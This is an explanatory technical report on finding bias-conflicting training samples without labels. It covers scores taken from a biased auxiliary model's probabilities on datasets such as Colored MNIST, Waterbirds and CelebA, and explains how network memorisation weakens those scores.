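# Scoring training samples by how hard a biased model finds them, and the problem of memorisation

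## What are bias-conflicting samples, and why look for them without labels?

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled pictures to sort new pictures into classes. It can learn to use anything in the training pictures that predicts the label, including features that have nothing to do with the class. Researchers built the Colored MNIST dataset to study this problem. It consists of handwritten digits in coloured ink, and the task is to name the digit. Most zeros are red, most ones are yellow, and each of the other digits has its usual colour, but a few zeros are green. A network that ignored shape and used only colour would still get nearly every training picture right. It would also call a red eight a zero, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues point out in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021).

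The usual terms come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). A bias attribute is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class, such as the colour of the ink. A training sample is bias-aligned if the bias attribute predicts its label correctly (a red zero) and bias-conflicting if the attribute predicts it wrongly (a green zero). The aligned share, ρ, is the fraction of training samples that are bias-aligned.

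Colored MNIST has 60,000 training images, so at ρ = 99% only 600 are bias-conflicting. Nam and colleagues spread these evenly over the nine "wrong" colours. Of roughly 6,000 zeros, about 60 are not red, and six or seven of those are green. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with photographs of cows and camels, where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand.

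### How ordinary training takes the shortcut

For a picture x, the network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The cross-entropy loss for the picture x is −log p(y | x), where y is the labelled class. The loss is 0.07 if the label is the first class and 3.07 if it is the second, so a model that is confident in the wrong class has a high loss.

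Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average of this loss over all training samples. It does this in small steps, each computed from a batch of samples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, which takes about 234 steps with 60,000 images and batches of 256. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training.

The average loss gives a green zero the same weight as any other sample. At ρ = 99%, a rule that uses only colour is right on 59,400 images and wrong on 600, so a network can achieve most of the drop in average loss without learning anything about shape. Finding out what the network has learnt requires a test set that breaks the link between colour and digit. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on such a test set, where the bias attribute is independent of the label. With ten colours equally common for every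 digit, a rule that uses only colour would score 10%.

Nam and colleagues measured this in 2020 on Colored MNIST and two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten object classes, and in the corrupted versions each class usually comes with one kind of damage. The first version uses effects such as snow, fog and pixelation, while the second uses mostly noise and blur.

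| Unbiased accuracy after ordinary training (%) | ρ = 95% | ρ = 98% | ρ = 99% | ρ = 99.5% | Unbiased training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 77.6 | 62.3 | 50.3 | 35.3 | 96.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 45.2 | 30.2 | 22.7 | 17.9 | 80.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 41.3 | 28.3 | 20.7 | 17.4 | 79.7 |

On the digits the network does learn some shape, since 50.3% is well above the 10% that colour alone would give. On the photographs its accuracy is much closer to 10%. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare two networks on the second corrupted version at ρ = 99% in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, an extended version of their earlier paper. The ordinarily trained network classified 99.6% of bias-aligned test images correctly, whereas a network trained without the bias classified 79.5% correctly. The biased network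 scored higher because it was recognising the damage, which is easier than recognising the objects.

Nam and colleagues concluded that a bias attribute damages a classifier only when it is easier to learn than the intended task. They reversed the Colored MNIST task, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit was the bias attribute. With 99% of training samples still bias-aligned, the network reached 99.97% unbiased accuracy, compared with 100% for a network trained on data without the bias.

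### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two other datasets recur in this literature, and both need care. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or lake background, and 95% of the landbirds have a forest background.

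CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, used here for the task of telling blond hair from non-blond, with gender as the bias attribute. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images for Waterbirds, with 56 in the smallest group, and 162,770 for CelebA, with 1,387 in the smallest group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the full breakdown, which adds up to the same totals.

| Dataset | Group | Training images |
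|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| | Blond man | 1,387 |

Later papers sometimes misname the Waterbirds groups. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest group, 73% of the data, as waterbirds on water. That group is landbirds on land, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports. The background is also a more reliable cue on land, where 98.4% of the birds are landbirds, than on water, where 85.2% are waterbirds.

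The term "bias-conflicting" fits CelebA less neatly. The shortcut "women are blond, men are not" would be right for 89,754 training images (55%), but wrong for the largest group, non-blond women. Gender is a strong cue only for men, 98% of whom are non-blond. In practice, the problem group is blond men, who make up less than 1% of the data.

Zhao and colleagues use altered versions of both datasets, Biased Waterbirds and Biased CelebA. They balance the number of images per class, whereas in standard Waterbirds landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. In their CelebA they also set ρ to 99%, so that non-blond women become rare too. Their figures on these two datasets therefore cannot be compared with figures from the standard ones, even where the network and the measure are the same. For ordinary training of a ResNet-18 (a common image network) on hair colour, with no attempt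 to remove the bias, Nam and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 70.3% and Zhao and colleagues 77.4%. The training data and the length of training differed, so the gap is not evidence about either group's method.

### Measuring the classifier and measuring the search

The groups in the Waterbirds and CelebA test sets differ in size, so for these datasets unbiased accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies. Many papers instead report worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four.

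The choice makes a large difference. You and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy was 97.0% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 57.0% for waterbirds on land and 35.7% for landbirds on water. If one weights the groups by their share of the training set, this network is 94.0% accurate. The mean over groups is 71.5%, and the worst-group accuracy is 35.7%. (The worst group here is not the smallest one, so rarity is not the whole story.)

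Evaluating a search for bias-conflicting samples requires different measures from evaluating a classifier. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are bias-conflicting, and recall is the share of all bias-conflicting samples that the method flags. Suppose a method flags 1,000 of the 60,000 Colored MNIST images at ρ = 98%, where 1,200 are bias-conflicting, and 900 of the flags are correct. Its precision is 900/1,000, or 90%, and its recall is 900/1,200, or 75%. A stricter threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall.

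Average precision doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced as the threshold moves down the list of samples ranked by score. A perfect ranking, with every bias-conflicting sample ahead of every bias-aligned one, gets 100%. A random ranking gets roughly the share of bias-conflicting samples, which is 2% in this example and 1% on Biased CelebA. An average precision of 30% can therefore be far better than chance even when many of the top-ranked samples are bias-aligned.

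### Why the annotations are usually missing

When every training sample is labelled with its group (its combination of label and bias attribute), the usual method is group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO). It computes the average loss for each group and trains the network to reduce the largest one, whereas ordinary training reduces the average over all samples.

GroupDRO works well when group records exist. After tuning both methods on validation data, Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.0 points, respectively. Results like these are the target for methods that must work without group records.

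Such records are harder to get than the benchmarks make it seem. Waterbirds has them because its makers chose the backgrounds, and CelebA has them because each face is annotated with 40 attributes. For other datasets, someone has to produce them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of classifying online comments as toxic or harmless, where mentions of certain religions or races are correlated with the toxic label. To form the groups, an annotator would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

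Labelling also requires somebody to know what to mark. Nam and colleagues point to the finding that networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, relied more on texture than on shape. It took a dedicated study with artificially restyled images to establish this. Pezeshki and colleagues go further and argue that the patterns that mislead a network may be invisible to people, in which case even careful annotation would record the wrong attribute. I find the cost argument firmer because it applies to any large dataset, while the invisibility argument depends on the case.

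### Scoring first, then training again

A network that relies on the shortcut fails on exactly the samples where the shortcut fails, so its failures can be used to find those samples without annotations. The methods in this report do this in two stages. The first stage trains an auxiliary biased model, a network whose only purpose is to rely on the bias attribute, and uses it to give every training sample a bias-conflict score between 0 and 1. The second stage trains the final classifier on the same data and gives more weight to samples with high scores.

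In the simplest version, Liu and colleagues train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, collect the training samples it misclassifies, and then train a second network on a dataset that repeats each of those samples many times. They still need group annotations for a small validation set, which they use to choose the settings. Nam and colleagues instead train both networks at once and recompute the sample weights at every step.

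To give both kinds of sample equal influence at ρ = 99%, each bias-conflicting sample has to be weighted 99 times as heavily as a bias-aligned one. Zhao and colleagues tested plain reweighting with the true annotations in place of scores, which shows how much reweighting could help if the search for bias-conflicting samples were perfect. At the best epoch, unbiased accuracy rose from 73.6% to 87.9% on Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, and from 77.4% to 90.7% on Biased CelebA.

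In practice, the scores are less accurate than true annotations, mainly because a large auxiliary model eventually memorises the exceptions and stops getting them wrong. The method also requires the training set to contain some exceptions. If every zero in the training set is red, no sample should get a high score, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply.

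## How does a biased model's probability become a score?

Zhao and colleagues, following earlier work, compute the bias-conflict score by subtracting the auxiliary model's probability for the labelled class from one:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

If the model relies on the shortcut, the score is near 0 for samples where the shortcut gives the right label and near 1 for samples where it gives a wrong one.

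This example has only three classes (zero, one and four), whose usual colours are red, yellow and green. The logits below are invented.

| Image (all labelled "zero") | Logits for zero, one, four | p(zero) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat red zero | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 0.064 |
| Green zero | 1, 0, 4 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| Untidy red zero | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.335 |

The model mistakes the green zero for a four, so its score is high. It classifies the untidy red zero correctly but with less confidence, so that score is in between. A model that used only colour would give both red zeros the same score, but real auxiliary models usually learn some shape as well, as the network of Nam and colleagues did on Colored MNIST.

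Zhao and colleagues treat a sample as bias-conflicting if its score is at least a cut-off τ. Any cut-off between 0.335 and 0.953 sorts these three images correctly. A worse scrawl in red ink would score higher and might reach the cut-off.

### The score as the size of a gradient

The score also measures how hard a sample pulls on the model during training. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits has one entry per class. For the labelled class the entry is p(y | x) − 1, and for any other class k it is p(k | x). The L1 norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of these entries:

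(1 − p(y | x)) + Σ_{k≠y} p(k | x) = 2 − 2p(y | x) = 2s

The sum over the other classes is also 1 − p(y | x), because the probabilities add up to one. The entries for the green zero are −0.953 for "zero", 0.017 for "one" and 0.936 for "four", so the norm is 1.907. A training step on this image therefore raises the logit for "zero" and lowers the one for "four". The neat red zero has a norm of 0.128, about 15 times smaller.

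Zhao and colleagues derived this identity to balance the two kinds of sample when training the final classifier, but it holds for any softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy. It also shows why training favours the shortcut at first. An untrained network with ten classes gives each about 10%, so every sample's gradient has about the same norm, and at ρ = 99% the combined norm for the bias-aligned samples is 99 times that for the bias-conflicting ones. Even with the later probabilities in the table, 99 neat red zeros have a combined norm of 12.6, against 1.9 for one green zero. When Zhao and colleagues tracked these totals during ordinary training, the gap narrowed late on, but by then the model was already biased and hard to correct.

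The identity applies only to the logits. The change in the network's internal weights also depends on its activations, so two samples with equal scores can change the network by different amounts. Each further training step also corrects the auxiliary model's predictions most strongly on the samples with the highest scores, so training tends to weaken the signal.

### Other ways to use the same probability

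Several methods use the auxiliary model's probability in a different form. The table applies three of them to the same images. The relative difficulty weight also depends on the final classifier's probabilities for "zero", which are assumed here to be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, from the top row down.

| Image | Score | Raw loss | On the list of misclassified samples? | Relative difficulty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
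| Neat red zero | 0.064 | 0.07 | No | 0.23 |
| Green zero | 0.953 | 3.07 | Yes | 0.86 |
| Untidy red zero | 0.335 | 0.41 | No | 0.37 |

The **raw loss** is −log(1 − s), so at any single checkpoint it ranks the samples exactly as the score does and gives the same average precision. Unlike the score, the loss has no upper limit. If the probability of the labelled class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the score barely moves (from 0.99 to 0.9999), while the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The loss therefore preserves differences among the samples that the model gets most confidently wrong, but a single extreme value can dominate an average. For example, a sample with a probability of 0.5 at two checkpoints has a higher mean score than one with 0.99 at the first and 0.05 at the second (0.50 against 0.48), but a lower mean loss (0.69 against 1.50).

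*Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (Park, Chung and Choo, 2024) uses the change in the loss instead of its level. The method smooths the biased model's loss for each sample and compares it with a reference value from early in training. If the loss has fallen, the sample is probably bias-aligned. The paper tests this on face photographs, 1% of which were bias-conflicting, and considers only candidates that most of several briefly trained models had misclassified. Of the candidates whose loss fell, 95.63% were bias-aligned. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the candidates were bias-aligned, since the share in the full training set is 99%.

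Liu and colleagues use a list of misclassified samples. The list ignores the model's confidence, so a sample the model barely gets wrong counts as much as one it gets confidently wrong. With two classes, the list is the same as a cut-off of 0.5 on the score. That equivalence doesn't hold with ten classes, because a sample with a score of 0.6 still has 40% of the probability on its correct class, and the model classifies it correctly if each of the other nine classes gets less than that.

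On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group. They made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. This 19.1% precision looks poor partly because it counts only one of the two bias-conflicting groups. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was. Combined with the group sizes, their figures imply that the list was roughly 19% waterbirds on land, 27% landbirds on water, 53% waterbirds on water and 1% landbirds on land. A little under half of the list was therefore bias-conflicting, and the largest group, waterbirds on water, was bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suggest that this group was so large because waterbirds are the rarer class.

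Discarding the model's confidence seems to have done little harm here. Replacing every image on the list with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86%. The final classifier depended on the mix of groups and hardly at all on which images were chosen from each group.

**Relative difficulty.** Nam and colleagues compare the biased model with the final classifier. If L_B is the biased model's cross-entropy loss on a sample and L_D is the final classifier's, the sample's weight in training the final classifier is

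W(x) = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

The weight is 0.5 when both models have the same loss on a sample, and approaches 1 when the biased model's loss is much higher than the other model's. This is useful for untidy digits, because difficulty that the two models share cancels out. However, the weight ignores how hard the sample is in absolute terms, so a sample on which both losses are 2 gets the same weight as one on which both are 0.001.

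The weight also changes as the final classifier improves. Once that classifier has learnt to recognise a green zero, L_D is close to 0 and W is close to 1, provided that the biased model still gets the image wrong. Nam and colleagues use a special loss to keep the biased model getting such images wrong. If both losses become tiny, W can swing widely because it is a ratio of two very small numbers. Nam and colleagues smooth both losses with a moving average to make training more stable.

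Recomputing the weights at every step may be a drawback. When Liu and colleagues refreshed their list during the second stage on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with a refresh every 10 epochs and 88.6% with one every 50. But they drew the new lists from the final classifier's own mistakes, so this is only indirect evidence about a method that keeps a separate biased model.

These forms are still in use. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition. One is the relative difficulty weight, with the same smoothing. Another multiplies the final classifier's loss by a power of the score, s^0.7. For the three images above, this gives weights of 0.15, 0.97 and 0.46. The green zero then counts 6.6 times as much as the neat red one, compared with 15 times under the plain score.

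### The assumption that the shortcut comes first

Every form of the score depends on the biased model learning the shortcut before it learns the intended task. Nam and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted training loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples. The loss on bias-aligned samples quickly dropped towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting samples rose at first and started to fall only once the bias-aligned loss had nearly reached zero. In the reversed task, where the network had to name the colour, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

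The score therefore detects only shortcuts that are easier to learn than the task. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because the harder attribute did almost no damage in the reversed task. But the evidence comes from datasets whose makers chose the shortcut, and a real dataset may contain one that is only slightly easier to learn than the task. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls several assumptions behind methods of this kind "tenuous", including the assumption that spurious features are learnt faster.

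### A theorem about early training

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which the assumption holds. In their setting, the label y and the bias attribute a are each either +1 or −1. The fraction of training samples with a = y is α, the aligned share that earlier sections call ρ. Each picture has a core part that goes with the label (the bird) and a spurious part that goes with the attribute (the background). The strengths β_c and β_s measure how strongly the core and spurious parts drive learning.

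The network outputs a single number h, and the margin m = y·h is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). At a margin of zero the model gives the labelled class a probability of one half, so the loss is log 2, about 0.693, and the score is 0.5. Theorem 1 concerns the case where

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

It states that there is then a period at the start of training when the expected margin is positive for every bias-aligned sample and negative for every bias-conflicting one. The loss at that margin is below log 2 for bias-aligned samples and above log 2 for bias-conflicting ones.

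The proof looks at how fast the margins move at the first instant. The expected output starts at zero, and on average every sample pulls with a strength of one half. For the core part all the pulls agree, which adds β_c/2 to the speed of every margin. For the spurious part, a fraction α of the samples pulls one way and 1 − α the other, which leaves a net share of 2α − 1. This speeds up the bias-aligned margins and slows down the bias-conflicting ones:

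- bias-aligned: ½[β_c + β_s(2α − 1)]
- bias-conflicting: ½[β_c − β_s(2α − 1)]

Under the condition, the speed for bias-conflicting samples is negative, so the model starts by getting them wrong.

With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the spurious strength must exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the core strength. The factor is 1.02 at α = 0.99 and 5 at α = 0.6. If β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.95, the margins initially change at a rate of 1.4 for bias-aligned samples and −0.4 for bias-conflicting ones.

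If the condition fails, for example because both strengths are 1, the speeds are 0.95 and 0.05. All the expected margins then become positive, so a list of misclassified samples based on those margins would be empty. The bias-conflicting samples would still have the higher scores, so in this idealised setting a ranking by score can still pick them out. However, ordinary differences between pictures could easily hide a small gap in scores.

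Fazla and Hashemi also prove a version in which the strengths vary from sample to sample. The condition then applies to each bias-conflicting sample separately. The loss on a sample with a faint background or an unusually clear bird may fall from the start, which would make that sample hard to find at any stage of training.

The theorem rests on strong simplifications. It uses the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats the network as infinitely wide. The kernel measures how much a training step on one picture changes the output for another, and it stays fixed in this approximation, whereas real networks learn new features as they train. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a spiked covariance model, in which a few strong directions carry the structure, here just two, one for the label and one for the attribute. Separate sets of parameters process the bird and the background,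 unlike in a ResNet. Finally, the bounds apply to the loss at the average margin over random starting points, which Fazla and Hashemi describe as the expected loss, although the actual expected loss can be somewhat higher.

They also trained a real network, a ResNet-50, on Waterbirds and recorded its average output for landbirds on land, using the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. This fits the theorem, but it covers only the largest group of one dataset.

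Fazla and Hashemi regard the result as a problem because they want to measure how hard the bird itself is to recognise, so they propose a two-part score. But a score dominated by the background is the right one for finding bias-conflicting samples.

The theorem guarantees this only for an early window, and it doesn't give the window's length. A companion result, which relies on a further approximation, gives the initial acceleration of the margins. In the example with speeds of 1.4 and −0.4, the bias-conflicting margin has an acceleration of about +0.35, so its fall is already slowing when training begins. The theorem also can't describe a fully trained network that has memorised its exceptions, because memorisation requires details specific to a single picture, and the theorem's basic version contains only two directions, both shared by the whole dataset.

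## Why do large networks memorise the samples the score should find?

If training continues past this early window, the auxiliary model starts to fit the bias-conflicting samples too, and their scores fall. A large network can do this without improving on similar pictures outside its training set, because it has enough capacity to fit each exception separately.

### Large networks can fit random labels

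Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured this capacity by training standard networks, with unchanged settings, on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, fitted the random labels of all 50,000 training images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 classes.

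Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n samples, where d is the number of input values per sample. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 103,072 parameters are enough to fit the 50,000 training images, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary training finds them.

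Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that often improves test accuracy, did not reliably prevent networks from memorising random labels. With weight decay, Inception and some simpler networks still fitted all the random labels, but AlexNet no longer did.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every training image, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had learnt the pattern that remained and memorised the rest. Similarly, in a biased dataset, a colour rule holds for 99% of the digits and fails for the other 1%. For a network that relies on colour, a green zero is much like a mislabelled four, except that a better rule, based on shape, would also explain the green zero.

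Capacity alone doesn't explain why training fails to find that better rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the related point that the random-label result implies only that architecture is usually not enough to explain when deep networks generalise, not that they cannot generalise.

### Feldman's memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without a given sample. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and its i-th sample (x_i, y_i), the memorisation score is

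mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i when A trains h on S without sample i]

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. If 98 of 100 networks trained with a certain green zero classify it correctly, but only 13 of 100 trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.85. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised if the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, still uses this as the standard definition.

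Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, use the probability that the network gives to the labelled class instead of the share of networks that get it right. In that version, memorisation has a simple relation to the bias-conflict score. If s_in is a sample's score when the model trains on it and s_out is its score when the model does not, then

mem = (1 − s_in) − (1 − s_out) = s_out − s_in

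Memorisation is therefore the amount by which training on a sample lowers that sample's own score. A bias-aligned sample scores low whether or not the model trains on it, so memorisation changes its score little. But the score of a bias-conflicting sample can fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which puts it among the bias-aligned samples.

Feldman also showed that the average memorisation score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. A large gap within one group is therefore a sign that the network has memorised many of that group's samples, provided the group's training and test pictures are alike.

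Measuring the memorisation score by leaving out one sample at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 samples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every run provided evidence about all the samples. They used 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, and the high scorers were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled pictures. Fazla and Hashemi use the sum of a sample's losses over all epochs as a stand-in for the score. This sum takes less compute, and earlier work had linked it to the memorisation score by a bound.

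Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut in which they trained one network on all the data, kept its internal features fixed and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. This failed completely to detect memorised samples. Most of the memorisation had happened in the deeper features, so leaving a sample out of the last layer's training did not remove its influence.

Memorisation can be useful. Feldman argues that many datasets have a long tail of rare subpopulations, some of which appear only once in the training data. A learner can't distinguish a useless oddity from the only example of a kind that will come up again, so fitting both is the best strategy. In one calculation, Feldman drew 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies followed a standard long-tailed distribution. About 17% of the samples were the only ones of their kind, and a learner that failed to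 fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

This argument assumes that fitting one rare sample helps with others like it. For a bias-conflicting sample, that depends on which of its features the network uses.

### A core feature, a shortcut and noise

Bayat and colleagues study this in a setting simple enough for a proof. The label y and the bias attribute a are each +1 or −1, and every input has three parts:

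x = (x_y, γ·x_a, ε)

The core feature x_y depends only on the label, and the spurious feature x_a depends only on the bias attribute. The last part, ε, consists of d random numbers with standard deviation σ_ε, which differ from sample to sample and carry no information about y or a. In a photograph of a cow, x_y would be the animal, x_a the background and ε the irrelevant pixels. The factor γ makes the spurious feature larger, and gradient descent learns larger features faster. In the training data a equals y with probability ρ, and in the test data with probability 1/2.

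They first simulated this with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5. Without noise, the model began by using the spurious feature, which was enough to fit the bias-aligned samples. It then had to shift to the core feature to fit the bias-conflicting samples, and it ended up classifying both kinds of test sample correctly. With noise, the model again began with the spurious feature, but it fitted the bias-conflicting training samples using their noise and kept misclassifying unseen ones.

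Theorem 2.2 states the result for a linear model trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. The number of samples n goes to infinity, the strength of the weight decay λ goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n, and ρ is above 0.501. The theorem has three parts:

- The model classifies every training sample correctly.
- If σ_ε goes to zero, the probability that the model predicts the true label y for an unseen sample goes to one.
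- If σ_ε stays above zero, d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ_ε√(d/m), where m = ρn is the number of bias-aligned samples, then the probability that the model predicts the bias attribute a for an unseen sample goes to one.

The condition d ≫ log n makes the noise of different samples nearly orthogonal, so the model can use one sample's noise without affecting the others. The condition on γ ensures that the model learns the spurious feature faster than anything else. With n = 5,000 training samples, ρ = 0.95, σ_ε = 1 and d = 1,000, the theorem requires d to be far above log n ≈ 8.5 and γ to be far above 0.46. The threshold for γ falls as m grows, so more data with the same bias makes this condition easier to meet.

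The proof simplifies the core and spurious features to exactly y and a. In the noiseless case, if w_y and w_a are the weights on these features, a bias-aligned sample has the margin w_y + γw_a and a bias-conflicting one has w_y − γw_a. The model can classify the bias-conflicting training samples correctly only if w_y is greater than γw_a, in which case the core feature also decides the prediction for every unseen sample.

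With noise, the margin of a bias-conflicting training sample is w_y − γw_a plus a contribution from its noise. This contribution can make the margin positive even when γw_a is greater than w_y. An unseen sample has different noise, which contributes almost nothing on average, so its prediction follows the shortcut.

### Why fitting the exceptions stops further learning

In a two-class linear model, each sample changes the weights in proportion to its score. A bias-aligned sample raises both w_y and w_a, while a bias-conflicting sample raises w_y and lowers w_a, so only the bias-conflicting samples move the model from the shortcut towards the core feature. Once the model has fitted them using their noise, their scores are low and they barely change the weights. Bayat and colleagues describe this as leaving "no more incentives" to learn the core feature.

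Consider, for example, a two-class model in which a sample with margin m has a score of 1/(1 + e^m). Suppose the shortcut gives a bias-conflicting sample a margin of −2, the core feature contributes nothing yet, and the sample's noise vector has a squared length of 100. A weight of 0.05 along this vector, with the sign of the label, adds 0.05 × 100 = 5 to the margin.

| Bias-conflicting sample | Margin from shortcut | Margin from noise | Total margin | Score |
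|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample before memorisation | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Same sample after memorisation | −2 | +5 | +3 | 0.05 |
| Unseen sample of the same kind | −2 | about 0 | −2 | 0.88 |

The memorisation score is 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83. The model is as biased as before, but the training score no longer shows it. The sample's push towards the core feature has also become almost 19 times weaker.

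The noise of other samples is nearly orthogonal to this vector. In 10,000 dimensions, the dot product of two such noise vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1, so the new weight changes another sample's margin by only about 0.05.

Memorisation is also fast. When the model takes a training step on a single sample, each feature changes that sample's margin in proportion to the feature's squared size. If the core feature has size 1, the step moves the margin 100 times further through the noise than through the core feature. But all the bias-conflicting samples share the core feature, so their updates to it add up. By this rough count, it would take about 100 of them for the core feature to move the margin as far as the noise does. The bias-aligned samples would help too, but only until the model has fitted them using the shortcut.

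The theorem describes an extreme case, in which the model completely ignores the core feature on unseen data. Real networks usually learn some of it, as the Colored MNIST network of Nam and colleagues did. The theorem is also about a linear model in the limit of infinite data, and the last step of its proof relies on an earlier theorem. The result explains how memorisation can preserve a shortcut, but we can't use it to predict how much a given ResNet will memorise.

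Bayat and colleagues found signs of the same process in a real network trained on Waterbirds. They estimated how much each training image influenced the network's prediction for that same image, which approximates the memorisation score. This influence was higher in the two bias-conflicting groups than in the bias-aligned ones. Memorisation-aware training, their remedy based on held-out predictions, lowered the values and made them more alike.

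They also show in a separate simulation that noise can be harmless. A model had to predict a number from a core feature, using training targets that contained small errors. When the noise in the inputs was weak, the model learnt the true relation and used the noise only to fit those errors. With ten times as much noise, it learnt the relation only partly and used the noise to fit much of the rest. Both models had a final training loss below one millionth, so the losses would not have shown which model had learnt the true relation.

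### Larger models and the cost of memorising

Four years earlier, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested directly whether larger models do worse on the rare groups. They used the true group labels to reweight the training samples so that all four groups counted equally. On CelebA they trained a small ResNet and increased its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they passed each picture through a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a linear classifier on those.

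| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error (%) | Worst-group test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, networks wide enough to fit all the data | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit all the data | 0 | 42.4 at best |

In both cases, average test error fell as model size increased, so selecting models by average error alone would have favoured the larger ones. But the larger models made the most mistakes on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training image in those groups correctly.

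These results depend on reweighting. Without it, worst-group test error was high at every model size. Auxiliary models for scoring normally train without reweighting, so the experiment doesn't show that larger auxiliary models rely more on the shortcut. But a large enough auxiliary model can still fit every exception in training and get similar test samples wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by the number of samples a model has to memorise. Many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent on a linear model tends towards the shortest. Memorising samples makes the vector longer, and in the worked example each memorised sample adds 0.05² × 100 = 0.25 to its squared length. Training therefore favours whichever feature leaves the fewest samples to memorise.

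Their simulated data show how this can favour the shortcut. Of the 3,000 training points, 300 are bias-conflicting, and the core features are much noisier than the spurious ones. A model that relied on the spurious features would have to memorise the 300 exceptions. The noise levels imply that even the best rule based on the core features alone would misclassify about 16% of all points, or 476, so the shortcut requires less memorisation. If half the points were bias-conflicting, the shortcut would leave 1,500 exceptions, and relying on the core features would require less memorisation.

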